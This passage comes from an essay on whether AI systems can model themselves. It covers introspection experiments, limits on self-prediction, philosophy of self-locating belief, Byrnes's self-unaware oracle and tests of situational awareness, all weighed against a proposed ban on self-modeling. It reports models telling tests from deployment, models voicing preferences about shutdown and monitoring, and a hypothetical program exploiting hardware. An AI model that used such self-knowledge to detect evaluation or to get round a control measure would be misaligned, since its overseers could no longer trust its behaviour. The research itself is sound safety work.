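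These results suggest that privileged access is unlikely to give a restricted system much knowledge of its own habits. But the language models in these tests had all been trained on text about AI assistants, and Blandfort and Pawar think the models' generic picture comes from that text. A system trained only on science would lack that picture, so it might be worse at describing itself even if its access to its own states were just as good.

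### Reports about activations

The best evidence for privileged access concerns what happens inside a network as it processes an input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that responds to a certain kind of input, such as the names of cities. The researchers fed each feature into the explaining model as if it were a word and trained that model to produce a description. For models with activations of a different width, they added a learned translation step. They scored the descriptions of features held out from training, and also tested the explainers on complete activations, which they had not trained on:

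| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Score on new features | Score on complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pre-trained translation step | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Li and colleagues also had models predict the effects of interventions. In one task, the researchers take an activation from "Rome is the capital of", insert it into the processing of "Paris is the capital of", and ask the model whether the answer changes and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted the exact outcome for itself in 64.0% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen's in 54.1%. The gap was wider when the models predicted how Qwen's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt, with Qwen scoring 83.4% and Llama 58.1%.

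Li and colleagues call this privileged access, but the earlier version of Llama described the features just as well as the target did. They found that an explainer does better the more its activations resemble the target's, and the pre-trained translation step raised the 70B model's score on new features from 63.9 to 74.1. The advantage seems to come from encoding information the same way as the target. The access therefore extends to a family of models, and an outside observer can have it too by using a closely related model. A system trained to explain networks like itself might still get better at reading its own activations, if someone gave it those activations.

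In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models notice their activations without receiving them as input. In the main experiment, he recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a word such as "dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to name the concept and report the injection before it had written the word, so that it couldn't infer the answer from its own text.

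Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and none of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. When it failed, it sometimes denied noticing anything while writing about the concept, and strong injections could make it lose track of who it was. Models that had only learned to predict text, without the later training that turns them into assistants, did no better than chance.

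Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in models with up to 72 billion parameters, but the effect depended heavily on the prompt. Adding a document about introspection lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, while a similar document raised the accuracy of a Qwen model. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reports that the effect depended strongly on the prompt, but some of it remained after controls. Its main conclusion is that models may notice that something has happened without being able to tell what.

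Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect the injection itself. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often classified these as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulation of the text" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. This is a serious objection for the open models, but Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, those models could correctly copy a sentence and also report a concept that he had injected while they read it.

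*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses a related worry, that an injection might cause a correct report while bypassing the state being reported. It cites an argument that detection is the strongest existing test against this, because a pattern for "dust" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected.

For a ban on self-modeling, the more important limitation is that the reports don't cover a model's size, optimizer or training data. A model that notices "dust" in its activations has learned something about its current state that it could not have learned from deep learning science. Lindsey similarly notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to, without having inspected anything. He also told the model in the prompt that the activations were its own, so the experiment supplied the self-identification that a restricted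 system might lack.

### Limits of self-prediction

Even complete access to its own states would not give a system a perfect model of itself. Suppose it tries to predict its next answer by simulating itself in full, including the simulation. The simulated system has to run a simulation as well, which contains another, and so on without end. If the simulation runs no faster than the system itself, and everything else the system does takes e seconds, then the total time T has to satisfy

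T ≥ T + e

which is impossible for any finite T if e is greater than zero.

A simplified self-model avoids the regress. If each model needs only a tenth of the computation of the system that contains it, the system and all its nested models together need 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …, or about 1.11, times the computation of the system alone, but every level leaves out most of the detail. A system can also avoid the regress by modeling something other than its current answer. Binder and colleagues used hypothetical prompts, and a model can predict how it would continue a sentence about a mountain without predicting its own prediction. A system can also examine a recording of its earlier state, as Minsky suggested.

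A prediction can also change the behavior it predicts, a problem that more computing power would not solve. The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay made this argument about people in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a scientist could work out from the state of your brain what you will choose. If you came to believe the prediction, your brain would no longer be in the state the scientist had examined, so the prediction might no longer follow. The scientist could make a prediction that allows for your belief, but it would be reliable only if you did believe it.

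The clearest case is a system that always does the opposite of what it predicts it will do, so any prediction it makes about itself is wrong. The physicist David Wolpert used similar reasoning in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) to prove that no device can correctly predict everything about a universe that contains it, whatever its computing power.

Most systems are less contrary than that, so a correct prediction may exist for them. Suppose a system chooses the more cautious of two options with probability 0.8 − 0.5p, where p is the probability it predicts for that choice. If it predicts 0.8, the true probability is 0.4. But if it predicts about 0.533, the true probability is also about 0.533, so the prediction is correct even after the system takes it into account. At least one such fixed point always exists when the true probability depends on the prediction without sudden jumps.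 The contrary system has none because its behavior jumps from one option to the other.

When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior, the models became better at predicting the behavior in the records. But the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. Repeating the measurement and training might make the predictions match the current behavior, if each round changed the behavior less than the one before.

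Self-prediction can also be easier when the prediction influences the behavior. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay from the MATS research program, defines actions as beliefs that become more likely because the predictor holds them. Someone who believes "I grab that glass of water" will usually grab it. By the same logic, a research system can predict its next experiment very reliably if it carries out whatever it predicts. The essay leaves open what happens when several parts of a system predict each other and their predictions depend on one another.

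Neither the regress nor the effect of a prediction on behavior prevents a system from knowing how it came about. Its training has already happened by the time it reads that weight decay removes memorized answers, so its beliefs about that training can't change what happened. It could therefore have a good approximate model of how training shaped it even if it couldn't predict its own next sentence. This part of self-knowledge bears most directly on building a better network.

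## Whether knowing all about networks is enough to know that one is a network

Knowing how training shapes transformers doesn't give an AI a self-model, because the AI would also have to believe that it is a transformer. Philosophers use the terms first-person or *de se* for knowledge that one recognizes as being about oneself. They have argued for decades about whether such knowledge adds anything to knowledge of the world. Their examples involve people and gods, but the arguments hardly depend on what kind of thing the knower is.

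### The shopper and the two gods

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, and finally Perry realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. But he stopped and fixed the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

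Perry argues that no name or description can replace "I" in this explanation. Believing that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Even seeing himself might not have been enough. If the store had had mirrors at the ends of the aisle, he could have pointed at his reflection, said truthfully "he is making a mess", and sped up to catch the man.

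The philosopher David Lewis published a purer example the same year, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) quotes it in full. Two gods know every fact about the world they live in. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because they see every part of their world equally well and can't tell where they are looking from. If they found out, they would learn something, even though they already knew every fact about their world.

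Lewis concluded that, contrary to what philosophers had thought, the object of a belief is a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. One can also write this property as a set of "centered worlds", each consisting of a world, a time and an individual. The gods know which world they are in, but neither knows which of two individuals he is.

Perry kept the existing account of the objects of belief but distinguished what someone believes from the state in which they believe it. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, and Perry himself could have believed it while looking in a mirror without recognizing himself. His behavior changed because he entered the state that people express by saying "I am making a mess". That state leads any considerate shopper to check their own cart.

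On both accounts, a system that studies transformers could know every result about transformers without knowing that it is one, and it couldn't find out by learning another result of the same kind.

Another of Perry's examples suggests how to test for the missing belief. A man who wrote a hiking guide is lost beside a lake in the wilderness that his book describes. He would give the same answers to a true-false exam about the heights of the mountains before and after he worked out where he was. Only his answer to a sentence like "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me" would change. Similarly, even a difficult exam about transformers wouldn't show whether a system knew that it was one, unless the examiner asked a question about "you", such as "Are you a transformer?"

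Even that test could miss a system's belief that it is a transformer, because the system could act on the belief without ever expressing it. Calado Barbosa and Perini-Santos (2022), in *For Their Eyes Only*, distinguish a disposition to act on a first-person belief from a disposition to say "I". People mostly say "I" to explain themselves when others are involved, or to save face in front of possible witnesses. A shopper who is alone can fix the sack in silence.

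### Acting without first-person belief

Some philosophers think there is nothing special to explain here. *Demystifying the Myth* (De Ponte 2022) quotes a 2013 book in which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call the entire topic "an illusion". Part of their case is that the same puzzle arises without the word "I". Somebody can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does, although they are the same person. Perry's discovery in the supermarket might just be another case of learning that two apparently different people are the same person.

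Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, also deny that action requires first-person belief. In their main example, François ducks under a table because somebody is about to shoot him. The usual explanation includes his belief that he himself is in danger. Their explanation refers to him only by name: François believes that François is in danger, wants François to be safe, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks.

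This explanation seems to leave out why François ducks and a bystander with the same beliefs and wishes doesn't. Cappelen and Dever answer with their Action Inventory Model. In this model, an agent forms all kinds of impersonal intentions, constantly compares them with an inventory of actions it can perform, and acts when it notices a match. The bystander may also intend that François ducks, but his ducking isn't in her inventory. Cappelen and Dever claim only that an agent could work like this, not that people do.

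An AI system fits this model fairly well. If the only training run whose settings it can edit is its own, it can change its own training without recognizing that the run is its own, much as the learned optimizers did when they trained each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* collects several replies. José Luis Bermúdez argues that an explanation is incomplete if somebody could have every belief and desire in it and still not act. François could have all those on the list and stay where he was if he believed he wasn't François. Other philosophers are not convinced. Ruth Millikan had earlier suggested that a mind could have an "active" name for itself, which it connects directly to knowing how to move its body. Someone with such a name could hardly doubt that it referred to them, yet it wouldn't work like the word "I". Ofra Magidor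 objects that many things, such as paralysis, can stop a person from acting, whatever they believe.

Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre object to the inventory itself. Ninan says that François and the bystander can both duck, so the contents of their inventories don't explain why only one of them does. Torre imagines that the bystander has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know about it. The action is in her inventory, but she still won't perform it. Torre says she lacks the belief that the action is one of her own.

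Perry replied in a 2019 book, and de Ponte thinks the reply is devastating. Perry says he never claimed that all action requires first-person belief, only that it explains what happened in particular cases. The comparison with Superman also covers only half of his examples. It fits cases in which someone believes the same thing in two ways, as in the supermarket, but not the case of Heimson, a madman who thinks he is David Hume. When Heimson and Hume each think "I wrote the *Treatise*", they have something in common, but Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, so they can't believe the same thing.

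Perry and his defenders seem to be right about people, who usually have to know what they can do before they do it. But Cappelen and Dever need only one possible agent that acts without first-person belief, and software is a good candidate. One of their imaginary agents is a demigod who can bring about some things by intending them. She never keeps track of which things these are, and intends whatever she likes. A program that issues commands with no record of its own permissions is much like her, because the computer will still run the permitted ones.

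### An oracle with no concept of itself

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes building an AI that never takes the step of self-identification. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, posted the idea on the forum LessWrong as "preliminary brainstorming". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and this one would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet. Byrnes calls it self-unaware if its model of the world doesn't specially mark the oracle, any part of it, or any consequence of what it does. An agent that learns by trial and error from rewards is not self-unaware in this sense, because its model specially marks its own actions.

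Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and reads news stories about an AI project that uses this supercomputer. It can learn everything in the stories, but Byrnes says it won't conclude "that is me", because as far as it knows there is no "me". He compares this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and contends that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective.

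Such an oracle could still know a lot about itself. Suppose its users ask for the least improbable scenario in which somebody cures cancer, publish the cure, and let the oracle read the newspapers. The oracle in Mexico is now an important part of the world, so the system will try to predict what that oracle does, perhaps after reading its own source code. If the users then ask about Alzheimer's disease, it might predict that the scientists in Mexico will consult their oracle. Byrnes suggests avoiding this by asking how a group with no access to AI oracles would find the cure. He also thinks the oracle could help improve itself if people asked about it in the third person.

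This oracle would meet the coverage and specification conditions but not the self-identification condition. A ban on self-modeling would require a system that studies neural networks to be much like this oracle, so the objections to the oracle also matter for the ban.

### Objections to the oracle

One commenter objected that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. An oracle that knew it had just written out a cure for cancer could better predict the next day's headlines. Byrnes gave the better answer about two weeks later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. The developers can choose all the training data, and its order, before training starts. Training then only corrects predictions about data that the system can't influence, so it doesn't push the system to learn about its own effects.

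This answer works for a system that only reads. A system that runs experiments on small transformers chooses what data it sees next, and it would do better if it knew that its commands have effects. But knowing that is much less than knowing what kind of system gives the commands. A system could learn that a higher weight decay setting leads to faster grokking, and that it controls the setting, without knowing that it is a transformer.

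The same commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody has any idea how to build one, or how to tell in advance whether a system will be one. Byrnes hoped that programmers could label some variables as part of the world model and others as information about the system, then prove that the two never mix, but he was still trying to understand how this would work. Such labeling is especially hard to picture for a neural network, since training sets the weights and nobody labels them.

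The discussion also led Byrnes to withdraw two of his examples. He had written that any deterministic computation is self-unaware because it gives the same answer wherever a computer runs it, but the commenter pointed out that an agent that learns from rewards can also be a deterministic program. The other example was a computer of unlimited power that searches for the algorithm that best predicts the internet. Byrnes had said that its model of the world would not include the statement that it was such a computer. He then realized that the question was whether the algorithm it found would be self-unaware, and that the answer was "not so obvious".

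Another commenter thought it would be enough to keep all information about the system out of its data, but doubted that anyone could. The commenter had worked for a company that removed personal information from advertising data. The result met the legal standard, but the company could still narrow each customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that keeping out all such information would be very difficult. He proposed instead to block the system's information about its own operations, such as the fact that it has just written a 0 to a register. Without that, he argued, the system couldn't connect what it does with what happens in the world, even if newspapers widely reported the consequences.

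The longest exchange was about whether a system has a boundary at all. Byrnes distinguished "Algorithm Land", where a program sorts lists or plays chess, from the "Real World", where transistors switch on and off. He thought a program could do any amount of searching in Algorithm Land without much danger, as long as it didn't know how the two were related. A commenter replied that this separation exists only in people's models. While learning, an algorithm might happen to discover a trick that exploits the hardware, such as accessing memory in a way that flips neighboring bits, and keep using it because it worked, without knowing why.

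The commenter imagined a program whose only goal is to fill memory with zeros and which ends up flooding the internet with traffic because doing so brings back more zeros. Byrnes accepted that a program could repeat lucky accidents like these, as evolution does, but he considered such a program much easier to control than one that foresees the consequences of its actions and plans accordingly. The commenter answered that evolution also has no foresight or self-awareness, yet produced human beings. The zeros story depends on a lot of luck, as the commenter admitted, so Byrnes seems right that foresight is the bigger danger. But the exchange shows that a system without a concept of itself can still affect its own hardware.

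Another comment gives a reason to think the concept of self is less important. The commenter argued that the danger comes from systems that choose their outputs by predicting the consequences. Adding "I am running on this specific computer" to a system's memory doesn't make it choose outputs this way, and a system that already does is dangerous even without that sentence. Byrnes replied that this might be true.

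In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also suspected that it would make the oracle worse at modeling the world, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. That would be a considerable drawback for a system that does research, which often has to check why it accepted a result. In a later note at the top of the post, he wrote that he was no longer excited about the whole approach.

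### Agents inside their environment

The argument about boundaries comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Their main contrast is with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of

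2^(−ℓ)

so that simpler environments count for more. It discards the ones that don't fit its observations so far and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic". AIXI is outside its environment, as a player is outside a video game, and affects it only through fixed channels. It also has to be larger than the environment it thinks about. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so AIXI cannot include itself among the things it considers. This leads to the well-known anvil problem, in which an AIXI-like agent could predict exactly how an anvil would crush the computer it runs on, but could not represent that this would end its own thinking.

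AIXI therefore has almost the opposite gap from Byrnes's oracle. It singles out its own actions but can't identify itself with any object in the world. To put such an agent into the world, somebody has to specify how its inner states correspond to physical events, for instance that its input is 1 whenever a certain memory chip holds a charge. A complete physical description of the chip would leave out whose input it is, which is the same problem Lewis's gods have.

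Theorists have made some progress on agents that can reason about themselves. One tool is a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above *p*. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. Allowing random answers solves the problem of the contrary system that always does the opposite of what it predicts. Suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly ½ and the random answer is allowed.

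Work from 2025 uses this idea to describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, and so have to learn about themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can discover what kind of program produces its actions, and that other agents run similar programs. But its record of the past already separates actions from observations, so the theorists have specified which actions are its own. The mathematics shows that self-prediction can be consistent, but does not explain how a system without such a record would come to identify itself.

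### Guessing that one is a network

Byrnes's comparison with Hume seems correct as a point about deduction. If none of the premises is about "me", no conclusion about "me" follows. But very few beliefs about the world follow from the evidence by deduction. A probable answer would be enough for a system trying to determine whether it was a transformer, and it would need surprisingly little evidence to reach one.

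Suppose an agent has a complete record of what a million memory chips hold at each moment. It knows that one of them holds its input but not which one. If the contents are random and independent, a wrong chip matches the agent's next input bit half the time, so after *n* bits the expected number of wrong chips that still match is about

1,000,000 / 2^*n*

This is about 1 after 20 bits and about 0.001 after 30. The agent could soon be nearly certain where it was, but it could not have deduced this from the record alone. It also needed two premises about itself: that it has an input and that one of the chips holds it. Lewis's gods can't do the same only because nothing in their experience favors one mountain over the other. If one of them felt the manna leave his hand, he would know which mountain he was on.

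The philosophical examples have to be strange because people in ordinary situations nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another of Perry's characters, Rudolf Lingens, who has lost his memory and is reading his own biography in the Stanford library. If he thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading that book, then learning that this man is in the Stanford library tells him where he is. Defenders of Lewis and Perry answer that the description helps only if Lingens already believes that he himself is the man it describes. That may well be true, but he does believe it, and a research system might think of itself as whatever is working on a certain experiment.

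A system would also have an easier task than Lingens or the gods, because it doesn't need to know which individual it is. A developer may run thousands of identical copies of a model, and a copy might have no way to tell which one it is. But to apply deep learning science to itself, it would only need to know what kind of system it is, and all the copies are the same kind.

The system could use its own performance as evidence of what kind of system it is. Suppose it has learned from its research that transformers pass a certain memory test 90% of the time and that other kinds of system pass it 10% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that it is a transformer by 9. If it starts with a probability of only 1%, the probability rises to about 8% after one pass, 45% after two and 88% after three, provided that the tests are independent. The better it understood how transformers differ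 from other systems, the fewer tests it would need to tell whether it is one.

The calculation fails if the system starts with a probability of zero, because multiplying zero by 9 repeatedly still gives zero. A system whose model has no place for "me" doesn't even have a probability to multiply. Byrnes wanted to build a system of this second kind, and that supports his claim about the supercomputer in Mexico better than the comparison with Hume does. The oracle would fail to recognize itself because its designers had left out a place for "me", and a system that had one could read the same news stories and make a good guess.

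Training, rather than a direct choice by the designers, determines whether a neural network represents itself, and predicting text may not require it to. Knowing where a document comes from and who wrote it helps a network predict the next word, but the source is a journal or a web page, not the computer making the prediction. A system trained only on science might have read "we trained a transformer" many thousands of times, almost always in the words of the people who did the training. Its situation could change once people start asking it questions and telling it how its last experiment went, because its input would then come from exchanges it takes part in.

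## Experiments on whether language models apply facts about AI to themselves

In theory, a system could infer from a few clues that it is a transformer, by combining what it learned about transformers in training with what it observes about itself. This would be an example of out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from facts that were learned in training and are not in the prompt. Researchers have tested it in language models since 2023. Nearly all of these models had learned from human text, and developers had usually told the more recent ones what they were.

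### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) wanted to forecast when language models would develop situational awareness, by which they meant a model's first-person knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, such as being trained or tested.

Their experiments tested a simpler ability, acting on a description. They invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German, and Aardvark, which gives a country's calling code. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on descriptions of the chatbots but gave it no examples of their answers. Then they asked it questions in prompts that each named one of the chatbots. When fine-tuned on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded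 17% of the time. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine a document about who made Pangolin with one about what Pangolin does. The best model scored 9%.

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a description could affect later training. They trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, with the reward

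reward = positivity of the answer + 10 if the answer is in German

where positivity ranges from 0 to 1. The prompt was in English and asked for a movie review. A model that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. A model that had not read about Pangolin never discovered the bonus and stayed at 0.94. A fact that a network has merely read can therefore change what it learns next.

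These models are very old, and current ones would probably do much better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model had identified itself, because the prompt indicated which chatbot's answer to give. The closest equivalent for a restricted system would be a prompt that called it a transformer. The system might then act on everything it had read about transformers.

Berglund and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was. This weakness matters for inference from clues, because a system that had read that transformers pass a certain memory test might not link the result to transformers when it passed the test itself. This would be less of an obstacle for a system that could look up the original study or write out its reasoning, neither of which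 the experiments allowed.

### From observations to a description

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether models could infer a fact that no single training document stated. They replaced the names of five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, with made-up labels. Each document gave the distance or direction from one of these cities to a known city at least 2,000 kilometers away. After fine-tuning on the documents, GPT-3.5 could name the city behind a label and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

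Other models learned whether a coin was biased from examples that each showed one flip, or learned the function relating two numbers from examples that each gave one pair. The ability was unreliable, particularly in smaller models that had to learn something complex. But in the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, who worked on both studies, recalled asking various alignment researchers beforehand whether models could do this. They said no for most of the results.

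A research system might identify itself in the same way, using its own test results instead of distances. But every document about Paris replaced its name with the same made-up label, so the model could connect the facts about it. The records of thousands of training runs may not mark any of the results as the system's own.

When developers fine-tune a chatbot on examples of its answers, the format does supply such a label. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) used this in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency, such as choosing risky gambles or writing insecure code, but never named it. When asked about themselves, the models described the tendency. This is closer to self-identification than the Pangolin experiment, because the models had no description to repeat and the question was about "you".

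However, both the examples and the question concerned the assistant, the character that developers train a chatbot to play, so the models may have learned that the assistant takes risks without representing it as a neural network. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. The study instructed models to play different characters, then tested which texts each character would recognize as its own. The more a character's activations differed from the assistant's, the less often the assistant claimed that character's text as its own, with a correlation of −0.88. The paper concludes that, to the extent that a model has a self, that self is mainly the assistant.

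What a model learns about this character can also affect behavior that the training didn't cover. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chua and colleagues trained models to claim to be conscious, the models also expressed a cluster of preferences about shutdown, deletion and monitoring. If a system took a fact about transformers to be about itself, that might likewise affect much of its behavior.

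### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The Situational Awareness Dataset (2024) tests self-knowledge more broadly, with about 12,000 questions in about 17 tasks. In the interview, Evans described several kinds:

| Kind of task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Facts about itself | Say when it was released or what architecture it has |
| Influence | Say what a language model can and can't directly affect |
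| Self-recognition | Tell its own text from human text |
| Stages of development | Tell whether a prompt comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or a test |
| Identity leverage | Follow the instruction meant for AIs and ignore the one meant for humans |
| Control of probabilities | Choose two words and produce them with set probabilities, such as 70% and 30% |
| Long monologue | Describe itself and its situation at length |

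The probability task comes closest to having a model apply deep learning science to itself. A language model has usually learned that language models assign probabilities to words. To do the task, it has to use that knowledge to control its own output, rather than write the text it normally would. Identity leverage also requires the model to act on what it is, which Evans said was surprisingly difficult for many models.

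The other tasks are harder to interpret because a high score can come from facts the model was given about itself. A correct answer about architecture, for example, may just repeat what a developer put in the training data. Models with assistant training generally did much better than base models, which have only learned to predict text, and adding basic facts about the model to the prompt raised scores further.

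The long monologue left more room for inference. Claude 3 Opus guessed correctly that it might be part of a study of self-awareness in language models, which the question hadn't mentioned. But it already knew that it was a language model and inferred only what was happening to it. Evans was more surprised by the base version of GPT-4, which had some success without assistant training. All 19 models in the 2024 comparison are out of date, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would score.

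### Recognizing one's own messages

A chatbot's input is one long text in which markers show who wrote each message. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models treat a text as their own when the conversation attributes it to the assistant. They put each of 150 short, neutral texts into a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user, or the system, which is where developers usually put their instructions. The wording never changed, and the model hadn't necessarily written any of the texts.

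The researchers credit a model with a functional self if it can tell what belongs to its own role apart from everything else. They divide it into a "self-index", an internal mark on the model's own messages, and "self-reference", the ability to recognize those messages. To find the mark, they compared the activations for the same text in the three roles:

R = distance between user and system versions / average distance from the assistant version to the other two

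For example, if the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 5 units from both, R is 0.2. The same calculation with the user version as the odd one out gives about 1.67. A layer carries the mark if the assistant's ratio is the smallest of the three for at least 80% of the texts.

Of 25 open models, 13 carried the mark beyond the first third of their layers. When the researchers asked who had written a message, seven models answered "you" clearly more often for the assistant's messages than for the others, and all seven were among those 13. If the mark and the ability were unrelated, the probability of this would be about 0.004.

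Li, Li and colleagues also edited the activations of six of the seven models. In each layer, they replaced the assistant message's values along eight directions with those from the user version. The models then almost never answered "you", although they could still report the last number in the message. The opposite edit made the models claim some of the user's messages as their own, though the effect was small in some models. The edits also changed the role that models took in a guessing game that never asked who had written anything. These results are good evidence that the models use the mark to distinguish their own messages from the user's.

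But the experiment doesn't show that the models know they are networks, because the answer option "You (the AI assistant)" already identified them as AI. A model could mark its own messages just as well if it believed it was human or had no beliefs about what it was. The ability can also depend on small details of format. When Qwen3.8-27B answered without reasoning first, removing an empty block that normally precedes its answers lowered its probability of answering "you" about its own messages from 0.79 to 0.10.

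For a restricted system, the most important result may be that the architecture alone doesn't produce the mark. Qwen3.8-27B has it, but two earlier models with the same architecture don't. The researchers conjecture that it forms when developers train a model as an agent and reward it for keeping its own records apart from everything else. They haven't tested this by comparing models before and after such training.

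If the conjecture is right, a system that learned to run experiments on networks could acquire the mark without reading anything about AI. It would need to distinguish its own commands from the results it received. It would then have something like the place for "me" that Byrnes wanted to leave out of his oracle, but would still have to connect that place to what it knew about transformers.

### Learning to write "I am an AI"

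In pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. It could learn what it is from text about AI in that data, from later training that teaches it that it is an AI assistant, or by inference from clues. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) compared the effects of pretraining and later training by counting phrases in the training data and testing small models at many stages of their development.

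One of the models, Pythia, learned from text collected before chatbot transcripts were common. Šekrst generated 42,500 continuations of prompts about consciousness and inner life. Only 62 contained an AI describing itself in the first person, and all 62 were accidental. When a prompt asked "Are you conscious?", Pythia tended to continue with the words of a human, such as someone being interviewed by a reporter.

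The training data for the other model, OLMo 2, included text about chatbots. Before assistant training, the model mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations. First-person descriptions were much rarer, and 74% of them came in response to prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. First-person descriptions made up only 0.8% of the continuations when the prompt just asked a question, so the model could write as a chatbot but didn't do so by default.

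First-person references to being an AI rose from 1.8% of OLMo 2's continuations to 31.1% after the developers fine-tuned it on a small set of example conversations. Šekrst had expected the pretraining text to have this effect, but it didn't, even after four trillion tokens. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion tokens in the pretraining text that Šekrst searched, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example conversations.

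The new self-description was not very stable. When Šekrst left out the markers that open and close the assistant's turn, the finished model referred to itself as an AI in only 5.2% of continuations, down from 33.8%. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by the river and jogs in the park. The model seems to have learned what to write in the assistant's place rather than a belief about itself that it applied everywhere.

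These models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst doesn't extend the results to much larger ones. The questions were also about consciousness rather than architecture, and a model that could identify itself as a transformer might not do so in a diary. Still, the experiment suggests that a network can be trained on a lot of text about AI without applying it to itself.

Pretraining might have more effect on newer models, because the web now contains a lot of text by language models. A network could predict such text more easily by relying on how it would continue the text itself, since a similar network wrote it. Berglund and colleagues thought it plausible that large models would eventually learn during pretraining what kind of model they are, perhaps because it makes their picture of the world more accurate. A system that had to predict the outputs of small transformers might also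 use its own workings as a shortcut. However, it could do so without concluding that it was like them, just as people can try a maze themselves to guess how it will confuse someone else.

Researchers have the least evidence that models can infer what they are from clues. The cities experiment shows that models can identify something from scattered facts, and Claude 3 Opus could guess that it was in a study, but neither result required a model to work out what kind of thing it was. To test that, researchers would need a model that nobody had told what it was.

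### Models trained on old text

Researchers have recently trained language models only on text from before digital computers existed. *Introducing talkie* (2026), by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. The model should therefore have no information about transformers, chatbots or training runs. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias to train it to hold conversations.

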